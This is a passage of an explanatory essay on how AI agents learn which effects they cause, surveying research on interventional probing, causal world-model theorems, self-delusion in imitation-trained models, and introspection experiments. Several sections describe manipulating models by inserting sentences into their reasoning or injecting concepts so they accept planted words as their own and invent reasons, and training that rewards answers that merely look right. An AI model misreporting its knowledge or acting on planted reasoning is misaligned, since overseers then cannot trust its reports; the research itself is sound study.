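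An intervention gives the right answer. If the agent sets a = 2 regardless of C, the average of s becomes 2 and the average of d stays at 0. The action no longer depends on C, so it no longer carries information about anything else that C influences.

Two older ways of describing control don't remove this difficulty. The first is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could transmit to the future state. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has an empowerment of 2 bits. Liu and colleagues object that empowerment is a single total, so the agent can't learn from it which features it controls.

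The total is also wrong if we count something else as the agent's action. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) calls one such error the schedule trap. In its example, an outside schedule determines the next state and the agent's actions have no effect, so the agent's empowerment is zero. Treating the schedule as the agent's action gives 1 bit instead. The coding agent would make this error if it treated the log clean-up schedule as its own choice.

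The second approach divides the state into a part that the agent's actions can influence and an exogenous part that they cannot. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) builds this division into the learner's model, so the learner does not search for effects that cannot exist. Other exogenous-state models try to learn the division, often with inverse dynamics. According to Liu and colleagues, these models still rely on recorded behaviour, so a distractor that moves with the controlled variables can be mistaken for something the agent can influence.

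### Acting at random

Liu and colleagues propose that the agent experiment on itself. They define its sphere of influence as the set of observed features that its actions can affect. Feature i belongs to the sphere if there is some component j of the action, some value u and some delay h of at least one step for which

P(feature i at time t + h | do(action j at time t = u)) ≠ P(feature i at time t + h).

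The test needs the do-operator. If it used ordinary conditional probability, the streetlights would wrongly count as something the agent can affect, because seeing the heating on makes it more likely that the streetlights are on too.

Interventional Boundary Discovery estimates the agent's sphere of influence before the agent starts learning its task. The agent first makes 80 baseline runs of 200 steps each, following a simple rule that produces wave-like movements and reacts weakly to the state. It then makes 80 more runs from the same range of starting points, choosing every action at random. For each feature in each run, the method calculates the average size of the change over 1, 5 and 10 steps, because some effects take time to appear.

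A feature that the agent doesn't influence should change by similar amounts in both sets of runs, even if it shares a hidden cause with the baseline actions. The method compares the two sets using Welch's t-test. With many features and three delays, some differences will look significant by chance, so the method also applies corrections meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the features it selects. The agent then learns the task using only the features identified as controllable. The 32,000 steps of probing take two or three minutes on one processor core.

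The researchers tried this on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged body walk. They added 6, 50 or 100 distractors to the true readings. Some drifted on their own, some imitated the statistics of the true readings, and some rose during a run, as an agent's rewards often do. In 11 of 12 combinations of task and distractors, agents that used the method matched agents that had the true list of features. The table gives average scores for five of the 12. The mutual information column gives the scores when the researchers selected the features that revealed most about the actions, using a number of features set in advance.

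| Task | Distractors | All readings | Chosen by mutual information | Chosen by random probing | True list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah_run | 100 | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
| reacher_hard | 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| walker_walk | 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| finger_spin | 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| hopper_hop | 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The count of 11 includes hopper_hop, where agents learned almost nothing even with the true list. The walker, which has 24 true readings, did best when it kept all 50 distractors. Random probing made the most difference when distractors greatly outnumbered true readings, as in reacher_hard, which has only six true readings.

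Inverse dynamics did better than mutual information but still made serious mistakes. In reacher_hard with 50 distractors, two of the six features it selected were distractors, and the agent scored 28 instead of 929. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to the two distractors. But because the method could select only six features, it also left out two true readings, and their absence may have hurt the agent just as much.

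The distractors in these 12 settings had no hidden cause in common with the agent's actions, so Liu and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test the heating problem directly. They let a hidden process disturb the actions, drive 12 extra distractors, do both, or do neither. With neither, selection by mutual information had an F1 score of 0.92 and inverse dynamics had 0.87. With both, mutual information fell to 0.40, selecting an average of 8.5 of the 12 extra distractors, and inverse dynamics fell to 0.73. Random probing scored between 0.93 and 0.95 in all four conditions. Shared causes explain why mutual information selected so many of the extra distractors, but they don't explain its whole decline, because its score also fell to 0.72 when the hidden process disturbed only the actions.

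Random probing also made errors. In this experiment, about 9% of the features it selected were distractors, more than the intended 5%. A stricter correction removed all the distractors and missed only slightly more of the true features.

The resulting list shows what an agent can affect in general. A simulated cheetah can learn from the list that it controls the angle of its knee, but not whether the knee bent at a particular moment because of its last action or because its foot hit the ground.

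### Outside a simulator

The method relies on four assumptions. The first is that the agent's actions either fully determine a feature or don't affect it at all. Real measurements are often mixed, like a room's temperature or the response time of a shared database. The method can still detect mixed features. When Liu and colleagues added features for which the agent caused only about 5% of the variation, it found all of them. But a yes-or-no list doesn't distinguish these from features that the agent controls completely.

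The second assumption is that the experimenter can replace the agent's actions with random ones. This is easy in a simulator, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a physical machine would need a procedure for exploring safely. A robot arm that moves at random may hit someone, and a coding agent that runs random commands on a live system might delete the customer database. The 160 runs must also start from comparable conditions, so someone would have to repair a broken arm or restore a deleted database before the next run.

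The third assumption is that causal relationships don't change while the agent is probing. In a shared workspace, a colleague may change the agent's permissions halfway through, so that it can no longer edit a file it could edit earlier.

The last assumption is that any real effect will show up in the chosen measurements. The standard version measures how much a feature moves from step to step, so it can miss an action that shifts the feature's average level without changing its movements. In one test it found none of six such features, but it found all six after a comparison of averages was added. It can also miss effects that take longer than the longest delay it checks, or that need a particular sequence of actions. An agent pressing buttons at random may never pick up a key and take it to the right door, and would then conclude that it has no influence over what lies behind the door.

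An agent can reduce the danger by randomising less. Liu and colleagues note that the random actions don't have to be uniform, as long as the agent draws them independently of any hidden cause. The heating system could toss a coin each evening to choose between targets of 19 and 21 degrees, which wouldn't bother anyone and would still show that the streetlights don't respond. But an agent that tries only cautious actions learns only what those actions affect. A coding agent can try more drastic commands on a copy of the system, but it will learn only about effects that the copy reproduces. For example, if the copy has no real users, the agent can't find out which commands would lock them out.

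## Whether competent action requires knowing one's effects

Random probing is a procedure that designers add so that an agent can find out what it affects, but a capable agent may not need it. If an agent had to learn what its actions do in order to succeed at a wide range of tasks, its success at them would be evidence that it had learned this.

The argument has three premises:

1. A capable agent chooses well for many different goals, or goes on choosing well when its environment changes.
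2. The best choice depends on what each available action would lead to.
3. An agent that keeps choosing well therefore makes choices that depend on those consequences, and in such detail that an observer could work out the consequences from the choices.

It follows that the agent's policy contains information about what its actions do. The third premise is the one that needs proof. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) shows only that some best controller follows a deterministic rule, which could be trivial, as Richens and Everitt point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). People often take the theorem to show that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result, and another followed in 2025.

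### Adapting to a changed world

The 2024 theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision in a world that someone has altered. The alteration might fix a variable at some value, shift it by a set amount, or make one of several such changes at random. The agent knows which alteration took place but gets no practice in the altered world. Its regret is the gap between its expected reward and the highest expected reward any policy could achieve.

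If the regret is zero after every such alteration, the agent's choices determine the whole causal model of the variables that bear on its reward, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If the regret is never more than δ, the choices determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. The error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The theorem assumes that no single policy is best in every altered world. It also fails in some finely tuned environments, but an environment drawn at random has zero probability of being one of them.

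The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches choices. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example whose numbers are applied here to a lawn. An agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether the lawn is wet or dry. With the sprinkler off, the lawn is dry with probability 0.7, which the agent knows and an observer wants to find out. The observer tells the agent that someone will turn the sprinkler off with probability q, and will otherwise soak the lawn. The chance of a dry lawn is then 0.7q, so the best guess changes from "wet" to "dry" when 0.7q passes 0.5, at q = 5/7. The observer sees the agent switch at 5/7 and calculates that 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. A similar test with the sprinkler on gives a probability of 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler must affect the lawn.

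The same reasoning applies to longer chains of causes. According to an Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, the agent must know how the direct causes of its reward work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

The agent's guess has no effect on the lawn, and the theorem assumes more generally that a decision does not affect the reward by changing the environment. This assumption fits prediction and classification but excludes most of reinforcement learning, where actions earn rewards by changing the environment. The proof also takes as known how the reward depends on the decision. The theorem therefore shows that a robust forecaster must know how sprinklers affect lawns, but not that an agent must know the effects of its own actions. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that change the environment, because excluding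 those decisions mainly simplifies their proofs.

Ceriscioli and Mohan proved such an extension for agents that choose optimally after every alteration. However, their algorithm takes as given which variables the decision directly affects and doesn't recover how it affects them. Suppose the coding agent's edit determines how long the service waits, and the wait determines whether a test passes. The algorithm could recover how the wait affects the test but not how the edit affects the wait, which is the agent's most immediate effect. Their fuller paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), also applies the approach to sequences of decisions by agents that see only part of the situation.

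### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. Its theorem is directly relevant to an agent's own effects because it concerns the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities must stay constant, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent also sees the whole state. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability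 P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches from one choice to the other. Suppose a button starts a machine on 70% of presses. The agent has to press it 100 times, resetting the machine in between, and can succeed in either of two ways: the machine starts at most r times, or it starts more than r times. The agent must commit to one of these outcomes, and its actions show which. When r is 50, "more than 50" is more likely. When r is 90, "at most 90" is more likely. A perfect agent switches at 70, the median number of starts, so an observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

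If an outcome has a probability of one half, and an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 sub-goals, the bound implies that we can estimate that probability from the agent's policy to within about 0.11. We can estimate it equally well from an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate, if its goals have up to 451 sub-goals. Even a poor success rate therefore implies an accurate model, provided the agent maintains that rate on goals with enough sub-goals.

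The bound can be too loose to show that an agent knows about rare effects. If deleting a certain file crashes a server once in 100 times, the permitted error for the agent with 51 sub-goals is 0.021, about twice the probability of a crash. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned that the deletion ever crashes the server. The agent's general competence therefore gives a designer little assurance that it knows about rare but serious side effects.

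Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result depends on goals that take more than one step. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that are optimal for goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Such an agent's policy may contain no information about how large the transition probabilities are. If one button is more likely than another to open a door, the agent only has to press the better one, whether it works 60% or 99% of the time.

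An agent can have a perfect transition model without knowing how the parts of the world affect one another. Suppose two gauges change together after an action because one drives the other. The transition probabilities give the chance of each pair of readings, but they are usually compatible with either gauge driving the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

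Neither theorem guarantees that training will produce a competent agent. Bareinboim and colleagues show that an agent that learns only by watching, however much data it has, can end up with a worse policy than one that experiments.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet it, because the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

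To test for this, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph with two nodes for every variable, one for the variable itself and one for its mechanism, the rule by which its causes determine it. The mechanism of a decision is the policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. If it does, the experimenter adds an arrow from that mechanism to the policy.

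In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

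| Change to the mouse's world | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | Right |
| It moves as chosen with probability 0.25 | 0.3 | Left |
| The cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | Left |

A mouse that has had time to learn about a change in the ice or the cheese will switch sides, so the graph gets arrows from both to the mouse's policy. A further check separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to changes in the cheese as well. The method correctly identifies the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the mouse's goal.

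A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch on a heater in a cold room even if someone had rebuilt the heater to cool. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes once training has ended. A language model with fixed weights might still pass the test for some changes, if it reads that a command now does something different and plans accordingly.

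The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph of the mouse left out the cheese, the method would identify the mouse's position as its goal.

The changes in this test last long enough for the system to learn about them. Kenton and colleagues distinguish them from interventions on a single episode, such as pushing the mouse left once. A mouse that adapts only from past episodes can't adjust its policy to that push. It can pass the test even if it can't tell the push from a slip.

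### Acting well from habit

Competence doesn't always require an explicit model of the environment. Lange and Kording note that model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without one, can produce adaptive behaviour, and that many organisms thrive with little ability to reason from an internal model. For example, a coding agent that always restores the last working configuration after a failure might do well for months in a project where configuration edits cause most failures.

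The theorems don't contradict this, since they apply to agents that succeed across many goals or many altered worlds. A habit that works in one narrow setting can fail when that setting changes. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which an agent's reward depends on a door, and a light changes with the door. An agent that wrongly treats the light as a cause of the reward can do well while the light works, but its policy may fail once the light breaks. An agent that can retrain after each change may also manage without knowing in advance what the change will do, so Richens and Everitt consider only agents that must act without retraining.

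The objection that the theorems rely on too broad a sense of "model" is harder to answer. Suppose an enormous table listed an action for every combination of goal and history. If the actions were good enough, the table would meet the 2025 theorem's conditions as well as a planner would, because the theorem applies to any policy, whatever produced it. An observer could calculate transition probabilities from the table, but nothing inside the agent would need to calculate them. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

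Other evidence suggests that some networks do use internal models. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which represented the state of the board internally. When researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match. However, a network could represent the board without modeling how each move would change it.

### The same model with opposite causes

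Even an agent that uses a perfect transition model may not know what it caused on a particular occasion. Suppose an alarm sounds half the time when an agent presses a button and half the time when it doesn't. In one building, the button is disconnected and the alarm sounds at random. In another, a hidden relay moves at random into one of two positions before each trial. In one position the alarm sounds only if the agent presses the button, and in the other only if it doesn't. The transition probabilities are the same in both buildings, yet by the but-for test, the agent's choice caused none of the alarms in the first and all of them in the second.

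The 2024 theorem doesn't close this gap, because the two buildings differ only in their counterfactuals, and the causal model that Richens and Everitt recover is only guaranteed to settle questions about interventions.

Suppose the alarm sounds on 80% of occasions when the agent presses the button and on 20% when it doesn't. After a press and an alarm, the probability that the press made the difference is between 75% and 100%. If we also assume that a press never prevents an alarm, the probability is exactly 75%, because 20 of the 80 alarms that follow 100 presses would have sounded anyway. Richens and colleagues similarly say that world models can support attribution given additional structural assumptions. An agent that saw the relay's position on a particular occasion would know whether its press had mattered then.

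In the environments the 2025 theorem covers, an agent can act perfectly without knowing which changes it caused, because it sees the whole state and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. Its goals may require it to remember which events have occurred, but not what caused them. If the coding agent could see everything relevant about its machine, including the clean-up schedule, it could decide how to replace a missing log without knowing what deleted the old one.

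When part of the state is hidden, knowing the cause of one event can help an agent predict the next. Suppose an agent finds that a log has been deleted. If a scheduled job deleted it, the job may delete the replacement too, whereas the agent's own command would do so only if the agent ran it again. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about hidden variables, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the world-model claim to partially observed settings.

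### Information the agent may not be able to report

Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities by giving an agent carefully chosen goals and recording what it does. They make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense, and an agent could make all the right choices without being able to state any of the probabilities.

Training an agent to answer questions doesn't automatically make it use this information in its answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a system receives a report and a question and learns a policy for answering, while its developers choose the training objective. If that objective rewards answers that merely look right, the system may do well without using what it has learned about its environment.

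Richens and colleagues suggest extracting an agent's model of the world from its behaviour, instead of relying on its testimony, and using that model to check whether plans are safe. This doesn't require access to the agent's internal workings, and the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. The method can still underestimate what the agent has learned, because an agent with a good model may plan badly. Examining its internal activity might then reveal more.

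## Recognising an action as one's own

To work out what its action did, an agent first needs to know which actions were its own. People usually know this without thinking. According to the comparator model, an influential theory of how they do it, the brain uses a copy of each command it sends to the muscles to predict what the movement will feel like, then compares that prediction with the actual sensation. If the two match, the person feels that they made the movement, which psychologists call the sense of agency. If someone else lifts the person's arm, the brain has sent no command and has no matching prediction, so the movement feels like something that happened to them. The same mechanism may explain why people can't tickle themselves, since the brain can predict the touch of their own fingers and discount it.

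People sometimes believe they caused something they didn't. In an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999, two people moved one computer mouse together over a picture of small objects and stopped every half minute or so. One of them worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the pointer to stop at a particular object, such as a swan. The other heard the object's name over headphones and rated how much they had intended the stop. They rated these forced stops as more intended when they heard the name one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Thinking of something just before it happened made people more inclined to believe that they had done it.

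### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A language model generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it picks one at random according to these probabilities. The program then adds that token to the text the model processes to calculate the next one. The model therefore processes its own words in the same way as a user's.

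Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how this can lead to an error they call self-delusion. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that it's tacos, and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers again. In records of human conversation, someone who states what is on the menu has usually seen it, so the statement is good evidence, but it is no evidence when a model that hasn't seen the menu produces it at random.

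A simple game illustrates the error precisely. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't state where the prize was beforehand. The model does well as a spectator, because although it can't predict which box the expert will open, it correctly predicts a prize once the expert opens one.

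Now the model has to play. It gives each box a probability of one half and happens to pick box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 in this calculation is the chance that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is the chance that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The model now assigns a probability of 1 to getting a prize, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2, but the real chance is one half.

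If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the chance of opening box 1 is some number q that doesn't depend on where the prize is, so it cancels:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½.

The error can occur even when the expert is imperfect. If the expert opened the right box 80% of the time, a model that treated its own choice as evidence would put the probability of a prize at 80%, when it should still be 50%.

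When a model chooses repeatedly, the error can outweigh the results of its choices. Ortega and colleagues give an example that amounts to choosing among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 isn't the best, so the odds that it is the best, compared with any other particular machine, should fall to a third. But the expert picks the best machine six times as often as any other, so a model that counts its own choice as evidence also multiplies the odds by six. Overall, the odds double, so the model becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best after losing on it.

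| Result of trying a machine | Change in its odds if the choice counts as evidence | Change in its odds if the choice is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays out | × 18 | × 3 |
| It pays nothing | × 2 | × ⅓ |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for 20 rounds each. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it picked machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and found the best one in all three runs. Across the last five rounds of each run, it chose the best machine 14 times out of 15.

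### When the error disappears, and how to train it away

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause of the expert's choices and their results, such as the location of the prize in the game with the boxes. If the model could see the prize before choosing, its choice would add no information, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The error also shrinks when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, a fast-food assistant with the menu in its instructions can learn little about the menu from its own sentences. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the problem because its model of the environment treats the agent's actions as settings chosen from outside, not as events to explain.

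For models that learn by imitation, Ortega and colleagues propose two kinds of training signal. In factual teaching, training compares the model's prediction of an observation with what happened. A model that opens boxes itself finds a prize half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with a probability of one half. In counterfactual teaching, the model predicts what the expert would do, then picks its own action at random, using the probabilities it predicted. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, whatever the model did. If the model tries machine 3, the payout is evidence about which machine the expert will recommend, but the choice to try it is not. The model therefore learns to ignore its choices as evidence while still learning from their results.

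Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, which a recording can't do. Once the model departs from what the recorded expert did, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording might begin with the model's action, but it might come from a game in which a different machine was best. Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings alone as an open problem.

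In a conversation, the remedy requires treating the model's own tokens as interventions and the user's as observations. Because nobody can say in advance which party will produce which words, the model would have to learn what each token implies both when it wrote the token and when someone else did.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Language models sometimes act on their own earlier words as if these were evidence. In one set of tests, models had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many steps. Mistakes in the record of earlier steps made new mistakes more likely, a problem *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were no less prone to it, but it disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Asking a model to check its own work did not fully solve the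 problem. Showing it only its most recent steps helped a good deal, but that is possible only in tasks that don't depend on anything earlier.

One possible explanation comes from the theory of self-delusion, with the writer's skill as the hidden common cause. In ordinary text, a page with several errors probably comes from a careless writer, who will make more. A model that treats its own errors as evidence of a careless writer would predict further errors and so produce them. The tests show that earlier errors had an effect, but they don't show that this explanation is correct.

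A model can also act on a conclusion that someone else inserted into its reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and added a sentence, in the model's voice, stating that on a second look a different move was correct. The sentence gave no new information about the grid. The model then had to choose immediately. If it had previously given its favourite move a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested move every time. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Controls with a neutral sentence and a supportive one indicated that the content of the sentence mattered, not just the interruption.

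### Greater confidence on a model's own text

A model could avoid such errors if it recognised which text was its own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in how confidently models predict the next token. They measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. It is 0.69 nats, the unit used here, when the model is split evenly between two tokens.

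Across several families of models, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own output than on other text. This held only for models that had been through post-training, the later training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Part of the difference could come from comparing chat replies with web pages, so G. and Lindsey also held the subject and format constant. They took five models' replies to the same 20 questions and had each model read all of them. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. Because each model served as both writer and reader, the result can't be explained by one model's writing being easier for all the models to predict.

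A base model, which has had no post-training, showed no such gap. The gap was also close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

Checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, show when the gap appears in training. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example replies, its entropy was lower on its own text only if that text appeared as the assistant's reply. The next stage, which trains on preferences between replies, extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text outside any conversation. A final stage of reinforcement learning widened the gap further. G. and Lindsey were surprised that the first two stages were enough to produce the effect, because neither requires the model to learn from its own current output.

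Part of the effect comes from surprise, which measures how improbable a token was according to the model's prediction just before it arrived. If that probability was p, the surprise is S = −log p. A model's own text usually contains few surprises, because the program picked its tokens using the model's probabilities. To test whether surprise affects confidence, G. and Lindsey added tokens to the same piece of text, ranging from the likeliest to quite unlikely ones, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly followed

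(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β,

where H is the entropy before the added token and H′ the entropy after it. The average surprise of a token drawn from the model's own probabilities equals H, so S − H is the surprise in excess of what the model should expect. More surprising tokens led to less confident predictions, and the strength of this relationship, a, was similar in base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero for web text and strongly negative in chats. In a chat, then, the model became more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

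The researchers also found patterns of internal activity that track surprise. Pushing a model's activity towards the high-surprise pattern raised the entropy of its output, and pushing it towards the low-surprise pattern lowered it. Doing the same with an internal representation of entropy hardly changed anything. The model therefore uses its internal record of surprise, although G. and Lindsey don't know exactly how it affects the output or what else contributes.

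### How far this resembles the human comparator

The human comparator and the surprise signal both compare a prediction with what arrives and respond differently when the two match. But the brain's prediction comes from the command that produced the movement, whereas a language model gets no separate copy of the choice that produced a token. If someone inserts the same token that the program would have picked, the model receives the same input and performs the same calculations afterwards, so it can't distinguish the two cases unless something outside it marks the difference. It can still estimate whether it was likely to have written the text.

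That estimate can be wrong in both directions. The program sometimes picks a token for the model's own text that the model gave a low probability, and other people's text can be predictable. G. and Lindsey note that text a model has memorised also gives low entropy, so low entropy alone doesn't prove authorship.

The human comparator also predicts a consequence of the movement, such as the resistance of a door, whereas the surprise signal concerns only the words. If the coding agent reads a delete command and finds it unsurprising, that is some evidence that it wrote the command, but not that the command deleted anything. G. and Lindsey didn't test their signal on agents, whose transcripts alternate between the model's own text and material from tools and files.

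### Recognising a prefill when asked

A model can also report outright that its reply contains a prefill. G. and Lindsey tested this with requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Post-trained models usually settle on a topic before they start writing and tend to choose the same one each time. Starting the reply with "Haggis is" went against the model's own choice of food, and the rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened in all eight subjects they tried. The effect was reversed in the base model, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a topic that was still undecided.

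G. and Lindsey then told the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its reply and, after it had answered, asked whether this had happened. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them in later calculations. To find out what the model's verdict depended on, they replaced the results stored for the request "Think of a food" with those for the request to describe haggis.

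If the reply really did begin with a prefill about haggis, the replacement made the model much less likely to report it. Before the replacement, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in the five subjects tested. Afterwards, the probability fell below 0.01 in four and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had chosen its own food, the replacement could make it report a prefill that never happened. The researchers produced this error in all eight subjects by varying when they made the replacement.

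The replacement worked even when they made it after the reply was finished, just before the model began its analysis, so the model must make the comparison when asked. When they applied only the part of the change along the patterns for entropy and surprise, the verdict stayed the same, while the rest of the change had the full effect. The model's greater confidence on its own text and its verdict about a prefill therefore rely on different mechanisms.

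G. and Lindsey take the stored results to represent the model's intention. But results from a request to describe haggis also record that the user asked about haggis. A model that only checked whether the reply suited the request would make the same mistakes, and so would a person who read the conversation with the altered request.

### An inserted word that the model accepts as intended

An earlier experiment handles this problem better because it keeps the request the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models an ordinary sentence and asked which word came to mind. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

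A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely reply, as any outside reader could, or by consulting what it had been preparing to say. To distinguish these, Lindsey used concept injection, which adds a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal activity. He obtained the pattern for "bread" by recording the model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracting its average activity for 100 other words. He then added the pattern while the model processed the original sentence, before the inserted reply. Although the text was unchanged, the model now tended to accept the word as intentional. It also made up reasons for having chosen it.

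Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and compared how often models disowned the word under several conditions:

- With no injection, models usually disowned it.
- Injecting a different random word served as a check that the effect depended on the match and not on the disturbance itself.
- Injecting the matching word after the inserted reply, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect.
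- Asking the model to copy out the sentence showed whether the injection had simply overwritten what it had read.

Timing also mattered in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment, in which a word affected people's sense of having acted only if they heard it shortly before the event. In both cases, a planted thought that came before the outcome and matched it led people to claim falsely that they had caused it.

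The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, and weaker in many others. It peaked when Lindsey injected the concept slightly more than halfway through the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. The model therefore seems to check its replies against its earlier internal activity, but how is still unclear. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, compare the reply with the intended one.

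### Attempts to repeat the injection results

Most follow-up work concerns another of Lindsey's tests, in which the model has to say whether someone has injected a thought and, if so, name it. Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time with the best settings, and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected. The results bear on whether a model's reports about its internal activity can depend on that activity. They don't settle whether a model can recognise its own replies, because the test is about noticing interference.

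*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tried to repeat the experiment and reports no successes in 400 trials. The author used a compressed version of the model and only two concepts, so the test might have missed an ability the model has. *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download, and traced the shifts in their answers to how confident each model already was in answering yes or no. On this account, an injection can change a model's answer without the model detecting anything.

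Other results are more favourable. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models could sometimes detect an injection in ways its controls didn't fully explain, although the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into a model's stored record of earlier text and stopped the injection before asking about them. The model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, reported the injection 0.3% of the time at first. This rose to 39.9% when the prompt explained how such detection might work, with false alarms in 0.8% of cases. A model may therefore hold information about its earlier activity that it doesn't report when simply asked.

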